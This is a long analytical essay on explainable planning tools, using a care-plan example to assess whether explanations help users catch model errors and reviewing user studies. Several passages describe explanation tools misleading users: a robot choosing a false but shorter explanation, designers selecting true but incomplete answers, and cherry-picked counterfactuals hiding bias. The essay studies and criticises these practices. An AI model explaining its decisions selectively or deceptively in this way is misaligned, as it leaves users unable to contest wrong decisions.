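A user can catch this only if the answer gives both hours and points. She can then see that the tool gives 2 hours of physiotherapy fewer points than 4 hours of home care. A physiotherapist who knows that an hour of physiotherapy should count as much as 2.2 hours of home care, not 1.6, would see that the tool ranked the two plans in the wrong order.

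### A missing rule

A display of constraints can't reveal a rule that nobody entered, such as the physiotherapist's leave. Someone who knows about the leave will see from the plan alone that it can't work.

She can also test what the model contains by asking for something she knows is impossible. If she asks for 7 hours of physiotherapy that week and the tool reports that this would lower the score by 2 points, the leave must be missing from the model. Similarly, if she knows the cap is 5 hours, an offer of 7 should make her suspicious.

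Why-not questions are less useful for repairing the model. In the method of Krarup and colleagues, the user and the planner must share a vocabulary, so she can't ask about leave if the model can't represent it. Her questions can only add constraints, so she can forbid physiotherapy this week to make up for the missing rule, but she can't remove a wrong rule. The added constraint applies only to the plan she is discussing, so the mistake will return unless somebody corrects the model.

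### A search that stopped early

Suppose the solver stops early at 9 hours of home care and 5 of physiotherapy, worth 85 points, although 8 and 6 would be worth 88. If the daughter asks for 6 or 7 hours of physiotherapy, the tool finds a better plan. If she asks for 8, the best it can find is worth 84, so the original choice looks right. Failing to find a better plan might allay a user's concerns, as Krarup and colleagues suggest, but it shouldn't allay them much, because each question tests only some of the possible plans and the solver may stop early again.

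The daughter can find this mistake without knowing anything about the case, because the plan fails by the tool's own measure. To find any of the other mistakes, someone has to know a fact that is missing from the model or wrong in it.

| Mistake | Active constraints | Every limit with its slack | Why-not answer | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget typed as £400, really £440 | Reveal it if they include the amount | Reveals it | Reveals it if she asks for more physiotherapy and sees the amount | The real budget |
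| Physiotherapy cap entered as 8 hours, really 5 | No | Reveals it | Reveals it if she asks for more than 8 hours, or if the tool offers her 7 | The real cap |
| Physiotherapy scored at 8 points, should be 11 | No | No | Reveals it if the answer gives both hours and points | How much physiotherapy should count |
| Physiotherapist's leave missing | No | No | Reveals it if the tool offers hours she knows are impossible | That the physiotherapist is away |
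| Solver stopped at 9 and 5 | No | Gives a hint, because £20 is unspent | Reveals it if she asks for 6 or 7 hours | Nothing |

The table omits counterfactual explanations because what they reveal depends on which change the tool picks. If it answers that home care would have to score 4 points instead of 5, the family gets no clue that the budget is wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call such explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They also argue that a person contesting a decision shouldn't have to prove the error, and that evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to trigger a review. By that standard, the daughter would only need to point out that her letter from the council gives a different budget.

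### Questions about the model itself

Some people want to know what the planning model assumes. Eifler and colleagues asked participants who had worked without explanations which explanations they would have liked. In 16 per cent of the answers, people wanted to know which wishes ruled out which others, and the researchers' tool explains this. In 14 per cent, they asked about the planning model, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect or whether a child's guitar could stay at the music lesson.

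These participants were trying to learn the rules of an invented task, so the model couldn't be wrong about the world. Their answers show that people notice when they don't know a rule, but not that they would notice if a rule were wrong. Still, a parent who knows that the music school has lockers could use the question about the guitar to find a real error. Eifler and colleagues think research on explaining plans may have neglected such questions.

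### Comparing the user's model with the tool's

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) start from the idea that the user also has a model, and that the best plan in the planner's model can look wasteful in the user's. Their method, model reconciliation, explains the plan by correcting the user's model until the plan makes sense in it.

Their example is the Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the danger would expect it to skip the tucking. The explanation is a single correction: driving requires a tucked arm. An explanation is complete when, in the user's corrected model,

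cost of the robot's plan = cost of the cheapest plan

To find the shortest complete explanation, the method searches through sets of corrections, starting from the user's present model.

Suppose the daughter believes the care plan's budget is £440. In her model, the best plan is worth 94 points, 6 more than the tool's plan. If the tool corrects her belief to £400, no plan beats the tool's, and the explanation is complete.

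But if the clerk mistyped the budget, the daughter was right, and the explanation replaces her true belief with a false one. The calculation is the same whether the mistake is hers or the clerk's. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the user may argue for changing the planner's model instead, but their method only makes corrections that agree with that model. A tool for finding mistakes should present the difference as an open question, such as "You expected a budget of £440, but the plan uses £400. Which is right?" This could work better than the displays in the table because it shows her the disagreement directly.

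This is difficult because the tool needs a model of what she believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it has one, in the same formal language as its own model. A care tool could instead prompt the family to enter the few figures they know, such as the budget and the dates of any leave, before showing them the plan.

The shortest explanation can also leave errors in the user's model. The robot's explanation omits that its torso has to be low and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. If the user later learns only that the torso has to be low, the plan will look wrong again, because she will expect a separate step to lower it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can make the plan look wrong again, but such explanations are usually longer.

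Some false beliefs make a plan look right. If the daughter wrongly thinks the physiotherapy cap is 6 hours, the plan with 6 hours is the best one in her model too, so the method gives no explanation. She may then waste time asking the service to raise the cap.

According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), people in user studies understood model reconciliation explanations and believed the explanations were necessary. These findings don't show whether people can use the explanations to find a mistake in the planner's model.

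### Steering users with true statements

A dishonest designer could use model reconciliation to make users believe false things. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) points out that the robot could give a false explanation because it is shorter, if corrections were not required to agree with the robot's model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that true explanations may be easier to compute, because there are fewer true corrections than false ones to search through. It also suggests that even the shortest true explanation could count as a lie by omission if it relies on the user's false beliefs.

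A tool's designer can steer users without stating anything false. If the daughter asks for 11 hours of physiotherapy, the cap and the budget each rule it out. An agency that would rather not discuss money can show her only the conflict with the cap. If she asks how her mother could get 8 hours, the agency can answer that giving home care less weight would be enough, and leave out that another £40 would be too.

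Huang and Grote discuss the same problem, which other philosophers have named explanation hacking. They point out that explanations that help people do better next time rarely show that a decision was wrong. In their example, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The first explanation gives him something to work on, but only the second gives him grounds to contest the decision. An organisation that fears complaints has a reason to give him the first.

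In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how far selection can change people's minds. They built a classifier that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They showed 41 law students either the classifier's actual rules or one of three simplified versions, and asked the students whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

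| What the students saw | Share who trusted the classifier |
|---|---|
| The actual rules, which use race and gender | 9.1% |
| A version with race, gender and criminal history | 10% |
| A version without race, gender or the criminal history they wanted | 70% |
| A version with the criminal history they wanted, but no race or gender | 88% |

"Criminal history" means earlier time in jail and missed court dates, which the students had picked as the most relevant facts. All three simplified versions matched the classifier's predictions at least 97 per cent of the time, so a version that matches closely can still mislead people. Only about ten students saw each version, but the gap between 10 and 70 per cent is too wide for chance alone to explain.

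The simplified versions were separate models that imitated the classifier, and they could leave out race because other facts about a defendant partly reveal it. A tool that answers from its own decision model doesn't need an imitation, so each of its answers can be exactly right, but it can still leave out whatever the user would object to.

### Why an auditor may not notice

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) show why this kind of selection is difficult to spot, even for someone with access to the procedure. They call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. In their fictional example, a bank rejects Alice for a loan. Bob, who explains the decision, claims to prefer explanations that change as few facts as possible. He tells her that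 she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that being a man would have been enough, which is only one change.

Bob can hide this by looking at the possible explanations first and choosing his criterion afterwards. In another example, a 30-year-old woman in a temporary job earns €25,000. She would get the loan if she were a man earning €28,000, or if she were 31 and earning €26,000 in a permanent job. One standard criterion is the number of changes, which favours the explanation about being a man because it changes two facts rather than three. If Bob uses the total size of the changes, which is also standard, the explanation about the job ranks higher because its total is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the other.

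The researchers also ran the test on census data, with a provider who secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider's stated criterion was the number of changes, checking ten people revealed nothing, but checking 100 turned up 8 explanations that exposed the avoidance. When the stated criterion was the size of the changes, which produces fewer ties, checking ten people was enough to expose it.

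An auditor who doesn't know the program's random settings is in a worse position. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that avoided sensitive facts and one that didn't. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided them needed fewer changes on average, so explanations that hide something can look better than ones that don't.

Auditing a decision model should be easier, at least if the model is small. An auditor with the model and the solver, neither of which the family usually has, can compute all the conflicts and see which ones the tool left out.

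### Possible safeguards

Hinns and colleagues conclude that providers should fix the selection procedure in advance, because manipulation is so hard to catch afterwards. A care agency could commit to naming every limit that blocks a request on its own. If someone requested 11 hours of physiotherapy, the tool would have to name both the cap and the budget. This takes little computation, since the solver only has to test the request against each limit separately. The rule would still miss limits that block a request only in combination.

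Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals, up to a set number of times, which gives the provider less control over which ones they see. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of their law students explore different explanations of the same classifier, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result is far closer to that of the students who saw the actual rules.

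A true answer can also mislead because people read too much into it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who follows a bank's advice and assumes that it will still apply when she is two years older. The paper proposes adding a card that states how far the user can rely on the explanation. The care plan needs such a card too, because a budget of £440 gives the mother 8 hours of physiotherapy only if there are 14 staff hours. If the agency then found 2 more, the best plan would have 10 hours of home care and only 6 of physiotherapy.

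### Reasons not to show everything

Publishing the whole model and every alternative would leave less room for selection, but it has costs.

These explanations can compromise privacy. Mr Shah, who missed out on a service, learned that his score would have to rise by 12 points. If he was competing with one other person for the last place, he now knows that her score is 12 points above his. Allowing unlimited questions can reveal more. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a robot that is meant to keep its goal secret. An observer who has the robot's planning program can run it with different possible goals until the output matches what the robot did. A cap on the number of questions makes it harder to uncover private information this way, but it also limits how thoroughly an honest user can check a decision.

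Explanations can also lead people to game the system. If families learn that two falls in a month would have brought more physiotherapy, some may report a fall that didn't happen. This risk is a reason to be careful with facts that people report themselves and nobody checks, but not to hide the budget, the cap or the staff hours, which a family can't change by filling in a form differently.

Explanations can also overload users. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a list of every difference between the two models is always a complete explanation, but can be far too long to be useful. Even the small rover task of Eifler and colleagues had over a hundred minimal conflicts. Huang and Grote show that the number of discrimination checks also grows quickly, because each combination of characteristics needs its own check. Someone might have got an interview as a white man, although being white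 or being a man would not have been enough alone. Two characteristics therefore need three checks, and ten yes-or-no characteristics need 1,023.

A program can run all those checks and display only the ones that would have changed the decision. The list of limits with slack is harder to shorten this way, because a cap that someone set too loose looks like the hundreds of correct limits around it. The tool could instead start with the figures that the user can check. The daughter would first see the budget and her mother's appointments, and the physiotherapist would first see the cap and the dates of her own leave.

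## Do people judge or improve choices better when they have these explanations?

People may not notice a wrong figure even when an explanation shows it to them. To find out whether explanations help, researchers need a task with a right answer and a comparison group that does the same task without explanations. Some studies have both, but others only ask people how satisfied they are with a plan or its explanation, and people can be satisfied with a bad plan.

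### Judging whether a plan fits

In 2020 Sukkerd and colleagues tested their trade-off explanations with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant had a set of priorities, expressed as prices for travel time (such as $1 per second), collisions and disturbing people. They judged whether a robot's route through a building was the best available at those prices. Half of the routes were the best available. The robot had planned the other half with different priorities, so a better route existed for the participant.

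All participants saw the route on a map, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw one to three alternative routes, each with an explanation of what it would gain and lose and why the robot had rejected it.

The researchers recruited 106 people and excluded 7 who couldn't work out the total cost of a route or failed a deliberately easy question. The remaining 99 judged three routes each, which makes 297 judgements. The researchers fitted this formula to them:

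log odds of a correct answer = 0.75 + 1.34 × (explanations shown) − 1.01 × (route doesn't fit)

Each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't. The odds are the number of correct answers for every wrong one, and the logarithm is the natural one. Converting the results into percentages gives:

| | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Route fits the priorities | 68% | 89% |
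| Route doesn't fit | 44% | 75% |

Sukkerd and colleagues write that people with explanations were "3.8 times more likely to be correct", but 3.8 is a ratio of odds. It can't be a ratio of probabilities, because 3.8 times 44 per cent is more than 100 per cent. For routes that fit, the odds rose from about 2.1 correct answers per wrong one to about 8.1. People with explanations were 1.3 times as likely to be right about those routes and 1.7 times as likely to be right about the others.

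Explanations still helped people judge routes much better, especially routes that didn't fit. Without explanations, people accepted 68 per cent of the routes that fitted and 56 per cent of those that didn't, so they could hardly tell them apart. With explanations, they accepted 89 per cent of the routes that fitted and 25 per cent of those that didn't.

People without explanations also didn't realise how badly they were doing. They rated their confidence at about 2.8 out of 4 whether the route fitted or not, although they misjudged most of the routes that didn't fit. Explanations raised average confidence by 0.4 points.

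The percentages are estimates for a participant of average ability and a question of average difficulty, not raw counts. The 95 per cent interval for the multiplier on the odds runs from 2.03 to 7.12, so if the 44 per cent is accurate, the 75 per cent could be anywhere from 61 to 85. The formula also assumes that explanations multiply the odds by the same amount for both kinds of route. The researchers looked for a difference and found no significant one, but 297 judgements may be too few to reveal one.

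### Did the reasons help, or the options?

The comparison group saw no alternative routes, so the study can't show which part of the explanation helped. Suppose the daughter thinks an hour of physiotherapy is worth 2.2 hours of home care. Then the plan with 8 hours of home care and 6 of physiotherapy is worth 21.2 hours of home care, and the plan with 4 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy is worth 21.6. If the tool shows her both plans, she only has to do the sums, but if it shows her only the first, she also has to discover that the second is possible.

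The same was true of participants in the robot study. Those with explanations could multiply each alternative's figures by their prices and see whether any route was cheaper, without reading why the robot had rejected it. A third group that saw the same alternatives without the reasons would have shown how much the reasons added. If the reasons added nothing, a tool could just list a few good alternatives.

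Doing the sums would work best for routes that fitted, since no alternative could be better. For the others, its success would depend on whether the explanation happened to include a better route. This might be one reason people with explanations were still wrong about a quarter of those routes.

The test was also easier than real life because participants received their priorities as a list of prices, whereas few families could put a price on an hour of physiotherapy. A route could be wrong only because the robot had used different priorities, which is like a care plan with the wrong score for physiotherapy. The study doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong budget or a missing rule.

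### Finding a better plan

In the 2022 study by Eifler and colleagues, participants had to improve a plan rather than judge one. They worked on the delivery, family-afternoon and rover tasks. Each wish was worth a fixed number of points, and participants had up to 30 minutes to collect as many points as they could. Half could ask the tool about conflicts between wishes, while the other half had to find them by trial and error.

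The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for online studies, until they had 50 in each group for each task. Participants earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 based on their points.

The average score was higher with explanations in all three tasks, but the difference wasn't always large enough to rule out chance. The table gives the p-value for each difference, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

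| Task | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Family afternoon | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rover | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the family-afternoon task, people with explanations had a significant advantage throughout. In the delivery task, the two groups progressed at the same rate at first, but people without explanations slowed down earlier, and the difference was significant from 15 minutes on. In the rover task, people with explanations started faster, but those without them caught up.

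Eifler and colleagues suggest that the rover task required more experience with the tool because it had more conflicts and a more complicated structure. They had invited people back from one task to the next, so they could compare newcomers with returning users. Among people given explanations, returning users did better on the rover task, although the difference in averages reached a p-value of 0.05 only at the end. Among returning users, explanations gave no significant advantage, with p-values of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.40 at the same three times. Returning users may also have done better because they were more capable or more motivated than people who didn't come back, rather than because of practice.

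The number of wishes in a conflict could also affect how much explanations help. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the study, with 40 people per task. The researchers designed the tasks so that most conflicts involved three or more wishes, because people can easily spot and remember a conflict between two. The rover task had more two-wish conflicts than the others, so its participants may have needed explanations less.

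The earlier version also found that people with explanations tended to do better. It used the same three tasks, and the two versions may share participants, so they don't count as two independent results.

### People who asked no questions

The way the researchers excluded participants in the 2022 study may make the explanations look more useful than they are. They removed people who hadn't meaningfully worked on the task from both groups, but they also removed everyone in the explanation group who had asked no questions. According to a footnote to this rule, the dropout rate was 25 per cent among first-time users of the tool and zero among returning users.

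Suppose explanations have no effect. In each group, three quarters of the people work hard and collect 80 per cent of the points, while the rest click through quickly and collect 40 per cent, so both groups average 70 per cent. If the researchers remove the quick clickers, who ask no questions, from the explanation group only, that group's average rises to 80 per cent, and the removal accounts for the whole gap of 10 percentage points.

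The actual bias is probably smaller, because the first filter should have caught many careless people in both groups. It could be in the opposite direction if some people asked no questions because they were doing well without help. But a gap in the delivery task is hard to interpret, because that task came first, when everyone was new to the tool. If the researchers didn't invite the removed people back, the same bias affected the later tasks.

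The researchers could have avoided this by comparing everyone assigned to each group, including people who never asked a question. The result would also be more useful to an employer deciding whether to install such a tool, since some staff will ignore the explanations.

### Points in place of preferences

Eifler and colleagues used points as a stand-in for what people want because they needed some way to tell whether one choice was better than another. They point out that existing programs could have found the selection with the most points straight away, but they meant the tool for people who are still making up their minds.

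Participants therefore knew exactly how much each wish was worth. They also had a progress bar, described in the account of the earlier version, that showed the highest possible score and how close they were to it. Participants who had reached 70 per cent of the maximum knew that it was worth searching further. A family planning care has neither kind of information, so it may reasonably stop once it finds an acceptable plan.

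The study is therefore decent evidence that conflicts help people get more of what they already know they want, at least in some tasks. It doesn't show whether conflicts help people decide what they want. Participants also didn't have to find mistakes in the tool, because its rules were correct by definition.

### Pictures of conflicts and example plans

A long list of conflicts is hard to read, and a tool that replans after every change can be slow. *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (Schmalz, Groß and colleagues, 2026) tested remedies for both problems, using the same family-afternoon and rover tasks and a variant of the delivery task.

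One group used a version of the tool like the one in the 2022 study. A second group saw the conflicts as a chart instead of a list. Bars show how many conflicts each wish belongs to, a grid shows how often two wishes appear in the same conflict, and columns of coloured dots show each conflict. The family in the care plan had two conflicts among its four wishes. The chart would show that 9 hours of home care is part of both, so giving up that wish would resolve them.

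A third group had the list but no example plans. The earlier tool had only shown people which wishes a plan satisfied, not the plan itself. The tool could check a selection against its list of all the conflicts in a few seconds, whereas making a plan took 25 seconds on average and up to 5 minutes. However, a plan sometimes satisfies extra wishes by luck, and people without plans never find out about these.

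Each group had 30 people. They watched an instruction video, passed a comprehension test and practised on a small problem before working on all three tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The researchers dropped a person's result for any task in which that person asked fewer than two questions, which left 26 to 30 people per group. This time the rule applied to every group, so it is less likely to favour one of them.

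Neither change helped consistently. Scores with the chart were about the same as with the list. People with the chart rated one type of answer as more helpful, but the researchers compared several questions, so a difference on one of them could easily be due to chance.

The paper is inconsistent about example plans. It reports only one significant difference in scores, with people who had example plans scoring higher than people who did not. Two passages place this difference in the delivery task, but the passage with the detailed statistics places it in the family-afternoon task, from 12 minutes on (p = 0.022 and 0.025 in two different tests). The researchers attribute the difference to the lucky extra wishes being especially useful in the delivery task, and this explanation fails if the difference was in the family-afternoon task.

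Schmalz and colleagues conclude that example plans offer no advantage to people who can see the conflicts. Their data don't support so firm a conclusion, because the one significant result favours the plans and the groups were small. A study with 30 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call fairly large. The study could easily have missed a smaller but useful benefit from either the chart or the plans.

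Everyone in the study had access to the conflicts, as did everyone in the family-afternoon experiment that compared typed questions with a menu. So neither study can show whether conflicts help people more than no explanation would.

### Understanding why, and why not

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, showed over 200 people examples of what a system did, with different kinds of automatic explanation, and then tested how well they understood the system. Explanations of why the system had behaved a certain way led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not behaved a certain way led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately.

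Krarup and colleagues cite this study as evidence that "why" and "why not" questions both improved understanding the most. The study's abstract treats the two separately and gives less support to "why not" explanations than that summary suggests.

A why-not answer may teach people less because it covers only one alternative. When the daughter learns that 8 hours of physiotherapy would take away 4 hours of home care, she knows about that plan but not what limits the others. Learning that the chosen plan uses up the budget and the staff hours would help her work out something about many plans.

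Why-not explanations may still suit a planning tool. Lim and colleagues studied context-aware systems, which respond to a person's situation, rather than tools that search for the best plan under constraints. Someone with a particular alternative in mind may also care more about that alternative than about how the tool works in general. And people can understand a problem better without making better choices, as happened with clear labels in the lake experiment by Oprean and colleagues.

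### Satisfaction with the explanation

Krarup and colleagues evaluated their warehouse tool with 20 volunteers, including students, engineers and software developers. The volunteers imagined working in the warehouse and questioned the robots' plan until they felt they understood it. Everyone could ask why-not questions and see the new plan beside the original. For ten of them, the tool also marked the differences in colour and highlighted the costs.

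The ten participants with highlighting gave the explanations a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 from the others. They also asked more questions, 5.1 on average against 3.7, and spent about three minutes longer with the tool. The study is evidence that people like to have differences pointed out. Both groups had why-not answers, so it can't show whether people are better off with them.

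The difference is also less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The researchers report a t-value of 5.57, which measures the size of the gap relative to the variation in the ratings, and a p-value of about 0.0000001. With 20 people, that t-value would give a p-value of about 0.00003. The much smaller reported figure is consistent with treating every questionnaire answer as if it came from a different person. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence, although either p-value would be significant.

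In their comments, one volunteer wanted the tool to show "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided", and another asked for an explanation in the form of a sentence.

### Fewer complaints

Zehtabi and colleagues gave 207 computer science students two or three scenarios each, all with a solution that was deliberately bad for the student. The students rated how satisfied they were and how much they wanted to complain before and after reading an explanation.

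Some participants read a full explanation, which listed what each person would gain or lose if that participant got what they wanted. Others were told only how much worse the solution would be overall. The rest read "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated", which was a sensible comparison because people may respond well to any explanation, even an empty one.

| Scenario | Satisfaction before | After apology | After full explanation | Wish to complain before | After apology | After full explanation |
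|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | 1.52 | 1.58 | 2.77 | 4.32 | 4.11 | 2.97 |
| Task allocation | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.59 | 3.82 | 4.00 | 2.89 |
| Wedding seating | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.54 | 4.42 | 4.15 | 3.42 |
| Vehicle routing | 2.14 | 2.04 | 2.92 | 3.89 | 3.64 | 2.85 |

All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5. The full explanation raised satisfaction by about 0.8 to 1.4 points, while the apology made little difference. People were still fairly dissatisfied, which is reasonable given how badly the solutions treated them.

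The researchers count a weaker wish to complain as a success. That makes sense if the decision was right, since a complaint would waste everyone's time. But if a clerk has mistyped the family's budget, the daughter should complain, and an explanation that discourages her does harm. The study couldn't distinguish these cases because it measured how people felt about a decision, not whether they could tell if it was right.

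In a second study, 40 computer science students and graduates saw either these contrastive explanations or counterfactual ones from Korikov and Beck's method. For shared storage, average satisfaction rose from 1.37 to 2.68 with the contrastive explanations and to 2.19 with the counterfactual ones. Participants' wish to complain also fell more with the contrastive explanations.

For wedding seating, average satisfaction barely differed. It was 3.23 before any explanation, 3.09 after a contrastive one and 3.00 after a counterfactual one. Zehtabi and colleagues say the results confirm their hypothesis that contrastive explanations improve satisfaction more, but the figures support this only for shared storage. The seating plan was less unpopular to begin with than the one in the first study, so there may have been less dissatisfaction for an explanation to reduce.

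### Why Edith has no desk on Thursday

*Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on people who used a real scheduling tool. The bank J.P. Morgan used the tool to decide who came in on which days during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had fewer desks than staff. The researchers' program, EXPRES, explains an unmet preference by listing the more important preferences that were met instead.

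In the main EXPRES example, eight employees share five desks, and Edith doesn't get a desk on the Thursday she asked for. The system's explanation is that three desks went to people who needed a minimum number of days in the office, one to someone with a meeting, and one to someone whose working group was coming in.

The researchers first asked ten managers and assistants who had made schedules with the tool to write one explanation for Edith and another for an employee in a team of 20. Each explanation took them over three minutes on average, while EXPRES took less than a second. None of their explanations met the researchers' standard, which required a valid reason for every occupied desk and the most important reason available for each.

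The researchers then showed 28 employees who had received schedules from the tool six explanations for each case, three from EXPRES and three from the managers and assistants. Each employee picked the three most satisfying for each case. EXPRES's explanations received 55 of the 84 choices for Edith's case and 51 of 84 for the other, compared with the 42 they would receive on average if employees chose at random.

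This result depends on which human explanations the employees saw. The researchers chose them for variety rather than quality. One explanation for Edith suggests that she might not have asked for Thursday, although she had.

The employees also could not check the explanations, because they saw only one person's preferences and schedule. The most popular human explanation for Edith, which 17 of the 28 employees picked, was that too many people had asked for Thursday. This leaves out that two of the five desks went to George and Charlie, who had neither a meeting that day nor a preference for it. They got desks because they could meet their minimum number of days only by coming in every day they were available. If Edith believed the popular explanation, she might ask her colleagues to choose other days, although it would be more useful to ask whether George and Charlie needed to come in so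 many days.

### Studies with professional planners

Most participants in these experiments were students or people who do online studies for pay. Eifler and colleagues say experts would be ideal but are hard to recruit. NASA staff would have been the perfect participants for their rover task, but could not take part for administrative reasons.

The managers and assistants at J.P. Morgan made schedules as part of their work, but they wrote explanations and didn't use them to check anything. The two laboratory schedulers tried Mischek and Musliu's tool, and the rover planners used Crosscheck, but the evidence from both groups also consists of comments and experience rather than a comparison with people who had no explanations.

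Haid, Tran and Fottner (2025), in *Explainability in AI-Based Scheduling*, describe their program for assigning workers to shifts using constraint programming. A website explains the program in four ways: an illustrated introduction, what-if scenarios, a game in which people try to make a schedule themselves, and a section with common questions and a quiz. In the what-if scenarios, users change an employee's availability or preferences and see how the schedule changes.

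The researchers surveyed 34 people, only some of whom resembled the production workers who would use the system. About a third said the introduction helped them most in understanding the system, about a third chose the what-if scenarios, about a third chose the game, and 9 per cent chose the questions and quiz. For style of explanation, 47 per cent preferred visualisations and 12 per cent preferred contrastive explanations. The 12 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the what-if scenarios are contrastive and also use visualisations.

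After using the website, 79 per cent reported more confidence in the program's schedules. The study had no comparison group, and nobody had to judge or improve a schedule. Haid and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified, or whether people would have gained it just from spending 19 minutes on the subject.

Results from the general public may not carry over to professionals, who could benefit either less or more from these explanations. A ward manager who has drawn up rotas for ten years probably knows which requests clash, so she might learn less from a list of conflicts than people who were new to an invented delivery problem. But she also knows her staff and ward. If the rota relied on a nurse who had left, she could spot the mistake from one line of an explanation, whereas participants in an invented task have only the facts the researchers give them.

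## Do explanations help people reject wrong choices, or only make them agree more?

An explanation can raise the number of correct verdicts without helping anyone spot a mistake. Suppose a care coordinator checks 100 plans from a tool, and 20 of them are wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 64 of the 80 right plans and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The table compares these results with what might happen if the tool added explanations that only sound convincing, or explanations that help her spot mistakes.

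| | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Correct verdicts | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 12 | 72 | 8 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 17 | 79 | 3 |
| Useful explanation | 76 | 5 | 91 | 15 |
| Accepting everything unread | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0 |

In a study that measured only accuracy, the persuasive explanation would appear to help, because her score rises from 72 to 79 per cent, but she would score even higher by accepting every plan unread. When most of a tool's choices are right, people can raise their accuracy just by agreeing more often. Satisfaction is no more reliable a measure, because she will probably be happier with a tool she disagrees with less often.

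The persuasive explanation makes her accept 5 more wrong plans and reject 12 fewer right ones, so it does net harm if accepting a wrong plan is more than 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is probably the case in care planning, because rejecting a right plan might waste an hour of her time, while accepting a wrong one could leave somebody with the wrong care for weeks.

### Better judgement or readier agreement

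The simplest remedy is to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong choices separately. With the persuasive explanation, acceptance of right plans rises from 80 to 95 per cent, while acceptance of wrong plans, called overreliance, rises from 60 to 85 per cent.

When both rates rise, it isn't obvious whether she has become better at telling right plans from wrong ones. Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

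d′ = z(share of right plans accepted) − z(share of wrong plans accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The idea is that each plan makes an impression on her, right plans make a better one on average, and she accepts any plan whose impression is above a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong plans, and it doesn't depend on where she sets the threshold.

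Without explanations, d′ is 0.59. With the persuasive explanation it is 0.61, so she judges plans no better than before and has only lowered her bar. With the useful explanation it is 2.32. (The acceptance rates in the robot-route study by Sukkerd and colleagues give a rise from about 0.3 to 1.9, so those explanations did improve people's judgement.)

People can also agree with a wrong tool without relying on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people whether AI-written sentences were accurate. People who never saw a fact-checking program's verdicts were still wrong 38.5 per cent of the time on sentences the program had misjudged. The researchers therefore count only the extra errors people make with the program's help as overreliance.

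Another way to tell the two effects apart is to record people's own answers first and count how many they change. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people chose meals for someone with diabetes before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right on their own, or 46 per cent. When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers, or 42 per cent, so correct suggestions changed their minds no more often than wrong ones.

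### What studies of AI advice have found

Most of this research is about predictions and answers to questions, not choices under constraints. For example, an AI judges whether a review is fake, and a person decides whether to agree. The results apply only partly to planning tools, but there are far more of them than there are results on planning tools themselves.

Early studies often made explanations look more helpful than they were. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cite an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people working alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, and people with an AI that explained its advice were right 74.6 per cent of the time. The AI was right 87 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by always agreeing with it.

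For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose questions that the AI answered about as accurately as people did. Participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Each group had about 100 people. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation.

Showing people the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation, improved their accuracy. On beer reviews, they scored 82 per cent unaided and 89 per cent with this help, while the AI alone scored 84 per cent. Adding explanations brought no significant further gain on any of the three tasks. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered people's accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions. On book reviews it raised their accuracy by 5 per cent, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes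 for themselves.

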